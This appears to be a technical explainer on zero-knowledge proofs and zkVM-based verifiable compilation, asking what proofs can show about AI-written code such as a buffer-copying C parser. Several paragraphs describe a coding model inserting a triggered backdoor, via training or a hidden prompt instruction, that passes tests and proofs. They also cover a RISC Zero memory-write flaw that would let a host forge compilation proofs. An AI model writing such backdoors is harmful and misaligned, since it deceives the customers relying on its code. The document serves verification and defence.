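# Zero-knowledge proofs and verifiable computation for AI-generated code and its compilation

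## How a computation can be proved without being repeated

Verifiable computation is a branch of cryptography that lets one party prove to another that it ran a specified computation correctly, without the other party repeating it. The first party supplies a cryptographic proof, a file usually far smaller than the record of the computation, and a short program accepts or rejects it. Blockchain projects are the heaviest users so far, but the method applies to any program, including a compiler, a test suite or an AI model.

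Such a proof is useful when an AI model writes code, someone else's machine compiles it, and the recipient sees only the finished file. This situation is now common. Anthropic's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026, by the company's own count in the prospectus for its stock-market listing. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the prospectus does not define a "contribution" and that no third party has verified the internal data. At Google, AI generated 75% of new code by April, according to chief executive Sundar Pichai in Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026).

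A recipient who has the source, the compiler and enough time can repeat the build. Many recipients have none of these, or the supplier will not share the source. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the same problem for people who buy AI services, where the computation runs on someone else's hardware and a provider could run a smaller model than the one it advertises.

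### Prover, verifier and statement

The *prover* produces a proof of a *statement*, a precise claim that is either true or false, and the *verifier* checks the proof. Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson (2026), in *Proving the Wrong Program*, write the usual form of a statement as F(x; w) = y. Here F is a public function, x and y are public values, and w is the *witness*, an input that makes the statement true and that the prover may keep private. For a build, w could be the source code, x a hash of that source (a short fingerprint computed from it) and y the resulting binary. F would hash w, compare the hash with x, and compile w. The statement would then be that the prover knows a source text with this hash and that this compiler turns it into this binary.

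Four properties are used to describe proof systems. *Completeness* means that an honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true statement. *Soundness* means that a dishonest prover cannot get a false statement accepted, except with negligible probability. A proof is *succinct* if it is short and quick to check compared with the computation it covers. A system is *zero-knowledge* if the verifier learns nothing from the proof beyond the truth of the statement. Many products with "ZK" in the name lack zero-knowledge because their users want succinct proofs and have nothing to hide. Zero-knowledge adds nothing to a proof of a build from public source, but a vendor needs it to keep the source secret.

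A cryptographic proof that a computation ran concerns one run of a program, while a mathematical proof about a program establishes a property that holds on every input, for example that a sorting routine always returns its list in order. The mathematical proof is a chain of logical steps from the program's text to that property, and a proof assistant, a program such as Lean or Isabelle, checks the steps without running the routine. The cryptographic proof leaves a tiny chance of error and depends on assumptions such as the strength of a hash function. It also doesn't show that the program is correct, since a prover can produce a valid proof that a broken sorting routine returned an unsorted list.

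People can prove cryptographically that a program in the Cairo language ran correctly, using a set of equations that a correct run must satisfy. *A verified algebraic representation of Cairo program execution* (2021) gives a mathematical proof, checked in Lean, that any table of data satisfying those equations corresponds to a real run of the program. The theorem does not cover the cryptography that convinces a verifier that such a table exists, so the reader has to trust that part.

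### From a run to an equation

Of the several families of proof system, the easiest to follow by hand is the STARK (scalable transparent argument of knowledge), which needs only hash functions and arithmetic on polynomials. Cryptographers call a proof an "argument" if its soundness holds only against provers with limited computing power. In practice, this covers all provers.

The arithmetic takes place in a *finite field*. Here, that means the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p, with results wrapping around at p. Division by any number except zero is exact. The example below uses p = 97, so 98 counts as 1 and −1 counts as 96.

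Take a program that squares a number three times, and let the input be 2. The prover claims that the output is 62.

The prover first runs the program and writes down an *execution trace*, a table with one row for the state after each step:

| Row x | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | the input |
| 1 | 4 | 2² |
| 2 | 16 | 4² |
| 3 | 62 | 16² = 256 = 2·97 + 62 |

A real trace has many columns, one for each register or other part of the machine's state, and perhaps millions of rows.

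Next the prover turns the column into a polynomial that passes through all four values:

T(x) = 4x³ − 7x² + 5x + 2

T(x) equals 2, 4, 16 and 62 at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3. The program's rule is that each row is the square of the row before, so the expression C(x) = T(x+1) − T(x)² must equal zero at x = 0, 1 and 2. *Isabelle/STARK* (2026), a formalisation of the protocol in the Isabelle proof assistant, uses the standard names for these conditions. A *transition constraint*, such as the one on C, relates one row to later rows. *Boundary constraints* fix the first and last values, here T(0) = 2 and T(3) = 62.

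A polynomial that is zero at 0, 1 and 2 is divisible by x(x−1)(x−2). So if the trace is right, there is a polynomial Q with

C(x) = x(x−1)(x−2) · Q(x)

and in this case Q(x) = 81x³ + 8x² + 64x + 40. The boundary constraints work the same way: T(x) − 2 divides by x, leaving 4x² − 7x + 5, and T(x) − 62 divides by x − 3, leaving 4x² + 5x + 20. A system with hundreds of constraints would not test each quotient separately. It multiplies each by a random number and adds them into one *composition polynomial*.

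Now suppose the prover falsely claims 63. The polynomial through 2, 4, 16 and 63 breaks the rule at x = 2, so the division leaves a remainder, x(x−1)/2, and no valid Q exists. The true and false polynomials agree only at rows 0, 1 and 2, so changing one of the four rows alters 94 of the polynomial's 97 values. Provers therefore evaluate the trace polynomial at many more points than the trace has rows, a step that *Topos* (2022), the design paper of a blockchain protocol, calls the low-degree extension.

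The prover then makes a *commitment*, a short value that fixes the data so that nobody can change it later. It computes T and Q at every point and builds a Merkle tree over the results by hashing each entry, then hashing the hashes in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. It sends the root to the verifier. To *open* an entry later, the prover sends that entry and the neighbouring hashes on its path up the tree, and the verifier recomputes the root. In a table of 2²³ entries (about eight million), that path is 23 hashes long.

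The verifier chooses a random point, say 10, only after receiving the root. The prover then opens T(10) = 54, T(11) = 72 and Q(10) = 30. The left side of the equation, 72 − 54², is 66 in this field. On the right side, 10·9·8 is 41, and 41 times 30 is also 66. The two sides match, so the verifier accepts. It has squared one number and done a few multiplications, without looking at rows 1 and 2.

The prover must commit to T and Q before learning the point. A prover who knew that the point would be 10 could make up any values for T(10) and T(11) and solve for a Q(10) that fits.

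### Why one random point is enough

A nonzero polynomial of degree d (one whose highest power is d) has at most d zeros, because each zero r contributes a factor x − r and a polynomial of degree d can have at most d such factors. If two different polynomials have degree at most d, so does their difference, which is zero exactly where they agree. They therefore agree on at most d points of the field.

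In the toy case, both sides of the equation have degree 6 because squaring T doubles its degree. A false claim can therefore pass at no more than 6 of the 97 points, a chance of at most about 6%. The prover who cheats by dropping the remainder x(x−1)/2 passes only at 0 and 1.

A six per cent chance of accepting a false equation is too high in practice, so real systems use a larger field. Many current systems compute with numbers of about 31 bits and combine four of them for the random checks, which gives a field of about 2¹²⁴ elements. With a polynomial of degree 2²⁰, roughly a million, a false equation passes the check at a random point with probability at most 2²⁰/2¹²⁴ = 2⁻¹⁰⁴, about one in 2 × 10³¹. This bound applies only to this check, not to the rest of the protocol.

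The argument assumes that the committed tables hold the values of low-degree polynomials, but nothing so far forces them to. A prover could keep the false trace, fill in the rest of the table for T with anything, and choose each entry of Q to fit, and the equation would hold at 96 of the 97 points. STARKs address this with a protocol called FRI, which tests whether a committed table is close to a polynomial of low degree. *A Comparative Analysis of zk-SNARKs and zk-STARKs* (2025) describes its main step as repeated folding, in which the prover splits the polynomial into even and odd powers, combines the halves using a random number from the verifier, and commits to the result, which has about half the degree.

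The even powers of T give −7y + 2 and the odd powers give 4y + 5, where y = x². If the verifier sends 3, the folded polynomial is (−7y + 2) + 3(4y + 5) = 5y + 17. If it then sends 2, the next fold is 17 + 2·5 = 27, a constant, so the verifier can see directly that it has low degree. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-Based Approach for Verifying the Computational Integrity of Power Grid Controls* (2022) gives the number of rounds for a polynomial of degree d as ⌊log₂ d⌋ + 1, which is 2 for T and 21 for a polynomial of degree 2²⁰.

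The verifier also spot-checks that the prover folded honestly. It asks for T at 10 and at −10 (which is 87 in this field), and gets 54 and 5. In this field, half their sum is 78, the even part, and their difference divided by 20 is 17, the odd part. Folding with the number 3 gives 78 + 51 = 129, which wraps to 32. The folded table at y = 10², which wraps to 3, should hold 5·3 + 17, which is also 32. One query could miss a table that is wrong in only some places, so the verifier repeats the check at many random positions. The number of queries determines how much protection this part of the protocol gives.

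In the protocol so far, the verifier has had to send the prover random numbers as they go. The *Fiat–Shamir* method removes this interaction. The prover instead hashes everything it has committed to up to then and uses the hash as the random number. The verifier later recomputes the hash and confirms that the prover used it. A cheating prover cannot choose a convenient point, because any change to the tables changes the root, which changes the point. It can still retry in private, altering some detail each time, until a lucky point comes up. This takes about fifty attempts for the toy proof with its dropped remainder, and about 2¹⁰⁴ for a proof with an error of 2⁻¹⁰⁴.

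*Isabelle/STARK* bases the soundness of the whole protocol on the limit on how many points two different polynomials can agree at, the difficulty of finding two inputs with the same hash, and the requirement that every random challenge come after the data it tests. *Every Bit Counts in Consensus* (2023) adds that the construction needs no trusted setup, in which some party must generate secret parameters and then destroy them.

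The toy proof is neither succinct nor zero-knowledge. Its openings take up more space than the four-row trace, and a proof becomes smaller than the trace only when the trace is long. The verifier also has the input T(0) = 2 and the values of T at 10, 11 and 87. Four points determine a cubic, so it can reconstruct the whole trace, including the 4 and the 16 in the middle. A zero-knowledge system pads the trace with random values so that the openings reveal nothing.

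### From a source file to a receipt

Writing such equations by hand for each new program is slow and error-prone. A *zkVM* (zero-knowledge virtual machine) avoids this work because its equations describe a processor, most often one with the open RISC-V instruction set, and so cover any program compiled for that processor. RISC Zero, SP1 and Jolt are widely used examples. Not all of them use the STARK method described above. Jolt, for example, relies on table lookups and a different interactive protocol called sumcheck, though its prover also commits to data before learning the random challenges.

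To use a zkVM, a developer first writes the *guest*, the program whose execution the prover will prove, usually in Rust. An ordinary compiler turns it into a RISC-V binary. The guest runs without an operating system, so libraries that read files or open network connections often fail. The zkVM's tools then compute a *program identifier*, a hash or key that identifies that exact binary. In RISC Zero this is the ImageID, and in SP1 it is the verifying key.

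A *host* program on the prover's machine then supplies the guest's inputs, and an executor runs the binary and records every instruction with its reads and writes. The guest decides which values to make public. Developers say that it "commits" these outputs, a looser use of the word than for the Merkle root above. Runs have to be repeatable, so SP1 replaces the operating system's random numbers with deterministic ones, according to *zkVM Security*, an overview by zkSecurity, a firm that audits such systems. If a check inside the guest fails, the guest stops without committing anything, and there is no proof of the expected output.

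The prover turns the trace into a proof. The toy program had one rule, but a processor needs many, which zkSecurity sorts into three groups. Each instruction must give the right result, so that adding 1 and 2 yields 3. Memory must be consistent, so that a read returns whatever the program last wrote to that location. Control flow must be correct, so that the right instruction runs next. The prover splits a long trace into segments, which several machines can prove in parallel, and then merges the partial proofs by proving that it checked them. Proving a program takes far more computation than running it, often by several orders of magnitude.

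The result is a *receipt*, which contains the proof and the outputs that the guest made public. According to RISC Zero's *zkVM Overview*, anyone with a copy can verify the execution and read those outputs. The verifier supplies the identifier of the program it expects but does not run the program.

If the check succeeds, and the zkVM has no bug that lets false proofs through, the verifier knows that the binary with this identifier ran to its end on some input and produced these outputs. The verifier learns which input only if the guest publishes it or a hash of it. If a guest runs a test suite and outputs "all tests passed" without also publishing a hash of the code under test, the recipient learns almost nothing, even if the proof is sound.

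The receipt also does not establish anything about source code, because the identifier comes from the binary. Tan and colleagues write that the proof "is bound to the binary and not to the source". In their SP1 example, an application called zk-img-editor edits a signed photo and publishes the result, and an AI agent wrote a patch that speeds up brightness changes. The patched source is correct on every input. But the compiler in the official toolchain for version 4 of SP1 contained a bug that made one comparison come out false when the user asked to darken the image by 128, so the guest published the original photo as the darkened one. SP1 would still prove that run. Neither reading the source nor a mathematical proof about it would have exposed the bug.

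### What happens between source and binary

The Rust compiler first translates the source code into two representations of its own, HIR and MIR, which it uses to check types and memory rules and make some early optimisations. It then translates the program into LLVM IR, the *intermediate form* used by LLVM, a compiler framework that several languages share. LLVM rewrites the IR in many optimisation passes and generates instructions for the target processor. *Assembly* is the readable notation for those instructions. An assembler encodes them as numbers, and a linker joins the encoded pieces with the libraries they call and fills in the addresses to produce the *linked binary*.

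One squaring step of the toy program, without optimisation and slightly simplified, looks like this on the way down:

| Form | The step |
|---|---|
| Rust source | `x = x * x % 97;` |
| LLVM IR | `%1 = mul i32 %x, %x` then `%2 = urem i32 %1, 97` |
| RISC-V assembly | `mul a0, a0, a0` then `remu a0, a0, a1` |
| Machine code | `02a50533` then `02b57533` |

The register a0 holds x and a1 holds 97. An optimising compiler would usually replace the remainder with multiplications and shifts, since division is slow, so no single instruction in the binary would correspond to the `%` in the source. Guest developers can hardly switch this optimisation off, because the computation needed for a proof grows with the number of instructions executed.

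The binary also depends on the compiler's version. SP1 pins both the Rust compiler and the version of LLVM that comes with it, so a project that moves to another SP1 release may get a different binary from the same source. The program identifier covers the whole linked file, including library code and start-up routines that neither the developer nor the model wrote.

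## Deciding which claim about the code needs a proof

Suppose a company asks a coding agent, an AI model that can edit files and run programs, for a small parser. The agent writes parse.c, about 2.4 KB of C that reads a length field from a message and copies that many bytes into a 256-byte buffer. The agent's operator compiles the file on a server that the company does not control and delivers the compiled program. The file's size is realistic for current tools, since Ron and Monperrus (2026) compiled 200 random C programs with a median size of 2.37 KB inside a zkVM for *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation*.

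Three lines of parse.c do the copying:

```c
size_t n = (in[0] << 8) | in[1];   /* length field, 0 to 65535 */
if (n > 256) return -1;
memcpy(buf, in + 2, n);
```

Here `in` points to the message bytes and `buf` is the buffer. Without the second line, a message could overwrite up to 65,279 bytes of the memory after the buffer, and an attacker who chooses those bytes can often take over the program.

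The customer could ask for a proof of any of four claims about this delivery. In the table, s is the text of parse.c, H is a hash function and h = H(s).

| Claim | Relation | Public inputs | Private witness | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Compilation:** this compiler turned this source into this output | H(s) = h and Compile(s) = b | h, the output b, the identifier of the compiler and its options | s | The source lacks the length check, and the compiler translated it faithfully |
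| **Testing:** the code passed these tests or this analysis | H(s) = h, H(T) = t and Run(s, T) = pass | h, t, the identifier of the test runner or analyser, the verdict | s, and the tests T if they are secret | The code overflows on a length that no test tries |
| **Safety:** the code never writes outside the buffer | H(s) = h and Check(s, φ, p) = accept | h, the specification φ, the identifier of the proof checker | s and the mathematical proof p | The code reads past the end of the message |
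| **Authorship:** this model wrote the code | W opens the commitment K, and the model with weights W answers x with y | K, the model's architecture, the prompt x, the response y | The weights W | The model wrote a backdoor |

The compilation claim is the most direct. Ron and Monperrus's receipt contains a hash of the source and the compiler's output. That output is assembly, so a customer who receives a linked binary needs a statement that also covers the assembler and the linker.

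For the testing claim, the statement must fix the tests T as well as the code, since an operator who could choose T could choose an empty suite. Even a good suite can miss the one length that triggers a bug. Suppose the agent had added the line `buf[n] = 0` to end the copied text with a zero byte. When n is 256, that line writes one byte past the end of the buffer. Tests with lengths of 10, 200 and 300 would all pass, and a proof that they passed would verify despite the bug.

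The safety claim covers every possible message, and nobody can run the parser on all of them, because there are 2²⁰⁶⁴ messages of 258 bytes alone. The relation therefore covers checking a mathematical proof p about the source s, and p covers every message. If the customer may see both s and p, it can run the checker itself and needs no cryptography. This is the idea of proof-carrying code, in which code comes with a machine-checkable proof that it obeys a stated policy.

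The authorship claim takes its form from *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026), which describes it for a single answer from a language model. A coding agent calls its model many times, and a typical response is an instruction to edit a file, not the file itself, so the statement to be proved must cover the whole sequence of calls and the rule that turns the responses into parse.c. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) proves an agent's whole transcript in this way, including a run of a real coding assistant.

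### Why one claim does not give another

A compiler translates whatever it receives, so a proof of compilation is just as valid for a parse.c without the length check as for the correct file. SLSA, an industry specification for tracing software from source to release, excludes code quality from its scope for the same reason. It also excludes producers who intentionally ship malware, citing SpySheriff, a supposed anti-spyware product that was itself malicious. A complete record of how SpySheriff's binary was built from its source would have helped only someone who could read that source.

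A proven compilation claim could have caught the event-stream attack. According to the essay *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix*, a new maintainer took over this popular JavaScript package and added a vulnerability that appeared only in particular circumstances related to bitcoin. Checking the signature would not have helped, because it shows only who published a package. But according to SLSA, the attacker published the malicious version without changing the public source, so a customer who demanded proof that the package came from that source would have rejected it. The proof would have succeeded if the attacker had put the malicious code into the source too.

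Proving who wrote a program and proving what it does are separate tasks. A proof that parse.c never writes outside its buffer holds even if the file's author is unknown. A known model can still write a backdoor, because someone trained it to or because its prompt contained a hidden instruction to do so. Suppose the model makes the parser open a network connection whenever a message starts with a certain eight bytes. The weights still match the commitment, the compiler still translates the source faithfully, and the tests pass unless one of them uses a message that starts with those bytes. The buffer safety proof also succeeds, because opening a connection writes nothing outside the buffer.

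An authorship proof also does not show that the agent tested its work. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a design for proving answers from commercial AI services, explicitly excludes the truth of outside tools' results from what it covers. If the agent ran the tests through such a tool and its model read "all tests passed", the proof shows only that the model received those words, which the operator could have typed.

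A safety proof about the source also doesn't rule out a compiler bug like the one that broke the photo editor. A customer who cares about the binary needs either a proof about the binary itself or three things together: a safety proof for the source, a compilation proof for the same source, and a reason to trust the compiler.

The verifier must check that all the proofs are about the same source. The hash h in the safety proof must equal the h in the compilation proof, and for authorship it must also equal the hash of the file that the model's responses produce. Otherwise, an operator could send a safety proof for one parse.c and a compilation proof for another. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025), a framework for auditing AI systems, makes the hash of the audited files a public input to every proof, so any change to the files invalidates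 the earlier proofs.

A proof about the committed files does not show that the operator runs those files in production, so a dishonest operator can keep producing valid proofs while running something else. A customer who receives the binary can hash it and compare the result with the committed hash. If the operator hosts the parser as a service, the customer also needs evidence of what the server is running. That evidence could come from a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area of a processor that can sign a statement of what ran inside it.

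### The specification problem

*Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix* warns that "a proof is only as good as the theorem that it proves". For example, the three lines of parse.c above never write outside the buffer, so a proof of the safety claim would be valid even though they contain a serious bug.

The code never compares n with the number of bytes that arrived. A message that consists only of a length field with the value 256 makes `memcpy` read 256 bytes from beyond the message, where the program may keep passwords or keys. These bytes all fit in the buffer, but the program leaks them if it later sends the buffer back to the sender. Heartbleed, the 2014 bug in the OpenSSL cryptography library, allowed reads of this kind.

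A customer could strengthen the specification to "never reads or writes outside the memory it is given". A parser that returns −1 for every message satisfies that. So the next step is *functional correctness*, a specification of exactly what the code must compute. For a message of m bytes with length field n, it could read:

- if m ≥ 2, n ≤ 256 and n + 2 ≤ m, the first n bytes of the buffer equal the n bytes after the length field, and the parser returns n;
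- otherwise the parser returns −1 and leaves the buffer unchanged.

This excludes the useless parser and, together with the rule on reads and writes, the leak. It doesn't cover side channels, such as a running time that depends on secret data, which need their own specification.

The claim to prove also depends on the byte order of the length field. The code treats the first byte as the high one. If the customer's devices send the low byte first, a message with five bytes of content starts with 05 00, and the parser reads the length as 1,280 and rejects the message. The proof would then be correct, but about the wrong protocol. No proof checker can find this error, because the correct byte order is in the devices' documentation. If the same agent writes both the code and the specification, it can make the same mistake in both, and the proof will still succeed.

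A useful way to review any of these statements is to look for the worst delivery that would satisfy it, such as the useless parser above. FlashProve-Next checks random samples of the model's computation, and its statement sets thresholds for how much may be wrong. Song writes that at the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the generated tokens (word fragments that a model outputs) in every response and still pass. Those defaults target a provider that saves money by running a cheaper model, which would get far more than half of the computation wrong. They are a poor fit for code, because changing the 256 in the length check to 65535 alters only a token or two. A threshold of a tenth needs 2,073 samples instead of 315, takes about 6.6 times as much proving work, and would still let that change through.

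Anthropic's FlashProve, a prototype from November 2026, proves which model gave an answer. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that the proof covers a version of the model that uses integer arithmetic and picks tokens deterministically. Commercial services usually run models in floating-point arithmetic and choose tokens partly at random, so the text they return may differ from what the proof covers. For such a service, the proof supports a weaker claim than "this model wrote parse.c". Gong and colleagues add that a valid proof does not show that a large model did the work, since a provider can declare a large architecture and fill it with weights that reduce it to a small model.

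Even a proof system's own stated guarantees need human review. FlashProve exists as a paper, a protocol with proofs checked in Lean, and the code that runs. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the team does not promise that the three match, and someone has to check the Lean statements by hand to find out.

Scaramuzza and colleagues require the auditor to compare the proved statement with the property that the regulator requires before issuing a certificate. For parse.c, whoever accepts the delivery should do this check, reading the statement before anyone pays for a proof.

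### When the proof has to hide something

If the verifier already has, or is allowed to see, everything in the relation, including the witness, the proof needs only to be sound and succinct. Otherwise it needs zero-knowledge too.

A customer who gets parse.c along with the binary doesn't need a proof of compilation. Ron and Monperrus say the same of open-source software, and of contracts in which both sides have the source, the compiler and the output.

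An operator that sells the binary but keeps the source secret does need zero-knowledge. The customer then can't compute the source hash h and needs to get it from someone it trusts, such as an auditor who has read the source. A plain hash is also a weak way to hide a short file, because anyone who guesses the text can confirm the guess by hashing it. The operator should therefore add a long random value to the file before hashing it. The proof hides only the witness, so a competent engineer can still recover much of a 2.4 KB parser from the public binary.

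Authorship claims about commercial models nearly always need zero-knowledge proofs, because the weights are among the provider's most valuable secrets. *Sable* (2026) is a proof system for language models that is not zero-knowledge and is meant for models whose weights anyone can download. Each proof reveals a little about the computation, and about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights. A coding agent that made 50 model calls per task, each with its own proof, would reach that number after 400 tasks. FlashProve hides the weights but not the architecture. Song's design is meant to hide the architecture too, along with hidden prompts and the model's private reasoning, which is necessary because proofs can pass from one customer to another.

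Secrets can also leak through the time a proof takes or through failures to produce one. According to Infobae, Anthropic warns that the time FlashProve takes to produce a proof could reveal something about the weights. Song points out that if a provider serves answers in floating point but proves an integer version, the two will sometimes disagree and the provider will be unable to produce a proof. Each failure depends on the hidden computation, so a customer who sends enough queries can learn about it from the pattern of failures.

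A customer may also want to keep its tests secret from the agent's operator, so that the agent cannot write code that passes only those tests. A zero-knowledge proof cannot hide the tests from the operator, because the operator has to run them to prove the result. The customer could commit to the tests, wait until the operator has committed to parse.c, and then reveal the tests.

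## Proving that a compiler produced this output from this source

To prove a compilation claim with a zkVM, the operator runs the compiler as the guest program. Ron and Monperrus published a working system of this kind, CosmicTurtle, in February 2026. It runs ChibiCC inside RISC Zero's zkVM. ChibiCC is a small C compiler that Rui Ueyama wrote to teach how compilers work.

The proof covers ChibiCC's own run as a RISC-V guest. ChibiCC outputs assembly text for x86-64, the type of processor in most PCs and servers, but the proof does not involve running that assembly.

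### Compiling parse.c with a proof

In the first of the procedure's three phases, which Ron and Monperrus call the handshake, the customer and the operator agree on the compiler's ImageID. RISC Zero computes this hash over the guest's initial memory, which includes ChibiCC's machine code. The customer also needs a reason to believe that the ImageID belongs to a genuine copy of ChibiCC. In *Prezta*, Wei, Ameer and colleagues (2026) address the same problem for a system that uses RISC Zero to control access to industrial equipment. They have a trusted authority sign the identifier of each approved program.

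In the second phase, the operator's host program passes parse.c to the guest. The guest computes the file's SHA-256 hash d, compiles the file to assembly a, and publishes both in the *journal*, RISC Zero's term for a guest's public outputs. The resulting receipt proves the compilation claim, namely that the ChibiCC binary with the agreed ImageID compiles some source text s with hash d to a.

In the third phase, the customer reads d and a from the receipt, hashes its own copy of parse.c and compares the result with d. It then calls RISC Zero's `verify` function with the ImageID from the handshake. The function, as defined in RISC Zero's *receipt.rs* (2025), first checks the cryptographic proof, which establishes that a run took place and that its details have a certain hash. It then hashes the details the customer expects (the agreed ImageID, a successful exit and the hash of the journal)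 and rejects the receipt if the two hashes differ.

If both checks succeed, s must be parse.c, since nobody knows how to find a second text with the same SHA-256 hash. So a is what the agreed build of ChibiCC produces from parse.c.

### Four attacks, and what the tests of them cover

Suppose the operator wants to deliver a parser without the line that checks the length. Ron and Monperrus consider four ways to attempt this kind of fraud:

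- **Source tampering.** The operator deletes the line and compiles what is left. The hash in the receipt is then the hash of the shortened file, which doesn't match the customer's parse.c.
- **Compiler substitution.** The operator compiles the real parse.c with a copy of ChibiCC that drops the comparison. That copy has a different ImageID, so `verify` fails with the agreed one.
- **Output tampering.** The operator compiles honestly and then changes the 256 in the assembly to 65535. This changes the hash of the journal, which no longer matches the proof.
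- **Replay.** The operator sends a genuine receipt for last week's parse.c, from before the agent added the check. The proof is valid, but the hash in the receipt belongs to the old file.

The defence against replay works only if the customer knows which version it wants. A customer who gets both the source hash and the receipt from the operator will accept an old hash with an old receipt.

Ron and Monperrus tried four attacks on 52 source files from the cryptographic libraries OpenSSL and libsodium, and verification failed every time. The attacks were making a minimal change to the ChibiCC compiler, renaming a function in the source, renaming a function in the finished assembly, and pairing a receipt with a different source file.

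These tests show that the verifier compares the right hashes. They don't test the soundness of RISC Zero, because none of them includes an attempt to forge a valid proof of a run that did not happen. Such a proof could contain the expected hashes, so the verifier would accept it.

A flaw that would have allowed this became public in October 2025. According to NIST's *CVE-2025-61588 Detail*, an entry in the US standards institute's vulnerability database, when a guest asked for input through the `sys_read` call, the host could send a specially crafted reply that wrote to any location in the guest's memory. The host could then run its own code there. GitHub rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10.

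For parse.c, the attack would start when ChibiCC requests the source file from the operator's host. The host would return data that overwrites part of ChibiCC in memory, and the altered program would publish the hash of the real parse.c alongside assembly that lacks the length check. The ImageID would still match because it covers only the guest's memory before the run, and the customer's other checks would also succeed.

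Ron and Monperrus used RISC Zero 3.0.0, which is in the affected range of 3.0.0-rc.1 to 3.0.1. Whether their guest contained the faulty code depends on which versions of RISC Zero's other packages they built it with. Anyone repeating the experiment should use 3.0.3 or later, which contains the fix.

Ron and Monperrus compiled each file both with a proof and in the ordinary way, but they report only the times. They don't say whether the two runs produced the same assembly, which would have been easy to check. The results could differ, since RISC Zero's processor has 32-bit registers and ChibiCC normally runs on a 64-bit machine. A compiler that reads numeric constants into a C `long` would handle 5,000,000,000 correctly on 64-bit Linux but corrupt it in the RISC Zero guest, where a `long` has only 32 bits. The proof would still verify because it covers what the binary did, as in the photo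 editor that Tan and colleagues describe.

### What it cost, and where the time went

Ron and Monperrus compiled 200 random programs from Csmith, a generator that compiler developers use to find bugs, as well as 31 files from OpenSSL and 21 from libsodium. All 252 compiled, and all the receipts verified. The test machine was a desktop with an 18-core Intel i9 processor, 128 GB of memory and two RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards, a 2018 model.

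| | Csmith (200) | OpenSSL (31) | libsodium (21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source size, median | 2.37 KB | 1.85 KB | 1.21 KB |
| Ordinary compilation, median | 0.0092 s | 0.0021 s | 0.0023 s |
| Compilation with proof, median | 78.91 s | 80.55 s | 82.28 s |
| Verification, median | 49.88 s | 48.64 s | 48.81 s |
| Receipt size, median | 2.79 MB | 0.52 MB | 0.52 MB |
| Source size, largest | 82.94 KB | 8.57 KB | 19.91 KB |
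| Compilation with proof, longest | 979.12 s | 104.83 s | 137.21 s |
| Receipt size, largest | 114.41 MB | 2.74 MB | 9.15 MB |

For a file the size of parse.c, the operator could expect to spend about 80 seconds producing the proof, and the customer about 50 seconds checking it. Ordinary compilation would take roughly a hundredth of a second.

A customer who has the source would compare verification with recompiling. Verification took about 5,400 times as long for the median random program and about 23,000 times as long for OpenSSL. Ron and Monperrus instead emphasise that verification was always faster than proving, which they take as confirmation that the proofs are succinct.

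The verification times are also strange. Receipts ranged from 0.21 MB to 114 MB, yet every verification took between 48 and 69 seconds. So about 48 seconds of each verification went to something that hardly depends on the receipt. It is unlikely to be the cryptography, since Wei and colleagues also use RISC Zero and report verifying a proof in tens of milliseconds.

Ron and Monperrus do not break down the 48 seconds. One plausible explanation is that their verification command did some fixed preparation each time, such as building the verifier program or rebuilding the ChibiCC guest to recompute its ImageID. If it rebuilt the guest, the customer would need a working toolchain, which the proof was supposed to make unnecessary. A production verifier would need to do this preparation only once, or not at all if someone the customer trusts supplies the ImageID.

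Even without the fixed overhead, the check would take tens of milliseconds, while ChibiCC recompiles files this small in 2 to 9 milliseconds.

The proving times also seem to include a large fixed part. The median OpenSSL receipt was less than a fifth the size of the median random one, which suggests a much shorter run of the compiler, but its proof took slightly longer. The fastest proof took 57 seconds, and beyond that the time grew with file size. A straight line from the smallest random program to the largest rises by about 11 seconds per kilobyte and predicts 82 seconds at the median size, close to the measured 79.

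That rate does not hold for library code. At that rate, a file the size of libsodium's largest would take about 277 seconds, but no libsodium file took more than 137. File size is only a rough guide to how many instructions the compiler executes. Library files often have long comments, which a compiler skips quickly, while Csmith fills its programs with dense expressions.

### Why the receipts are so large

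The largest receipt was more than a thousand times the size of its source file, which is surprising for a succinct proof and is probably due to a default setting.

RISC Zero's *Proof System Overview* distinguishes a *composite* receipt, which collects the proofs for the separate segments of a run, from a *succinct* receipt, which has a single proof for the whole run. According to RISC Zero's *Struct ProverOpts*, composite receipts grow linearly with the length of the run and succinct ones stay the same size. The default is composite, and RISC Zero's *Shrink-Wrapping Proofs* warns that the result "can be quite large". Ron and Monperrus's receipts grew in proportion to the source, as composite ones would.

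The prover shrinks a composite receipt by merging its segment proofs through *recursion*. RISC Zero's *Recursive Proving* describes a program called `lift` that checks one segment's proof and produces a new proof of that check, in a standard form that takes the same time to verify however long the segment was. A program called `join` then checks two of these proofs and produces one that covers both. The prover repeats the joins until one proof is left. A run of 400 segments needs 400 lifts and 399 joins, and the joins take nine rounds because each round halves the number of proofs.

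The final proof is about 200 KB. The prover can shrink it further by converting it to a proof in Groth16, a different proof system whose proofs are small enough to check on a blockchain.

CosmicTurtle's journal contains the whole assembly text, and recursion would not shrink it. A better design would have the guest publish a hash of the assembly and the operator send the text separately. The customer would then hash the text and check it against the published hash. With this change and recursion, the receipt for an 83 KB source file would be about 200 KB instead of 114 MB, though recursion would add proving work.

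### What the customer gains

The proof helps a customer who does not have the compiler or cannot reproduce the environment in which it ran.

Ron and Monperrus mention medical devices, aircraft software and payment systems, where regulators want documented evidence that the software in use corresponds to the reviewed source. A manufacturer could prove its official build once and file the receipt. An auditor could check it years later without having to find and run the old compiler.

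The proof would help most with toolchains that are hard to install or no longer run on current machines. The experiment doesn't yet demonstrate this case, because its compiler is small, free and easy to build. A large optimising compiler such as Clang executes far more instructions per line of source, so proving its execution would take far more computation.

### Which files ChibiCC could compile

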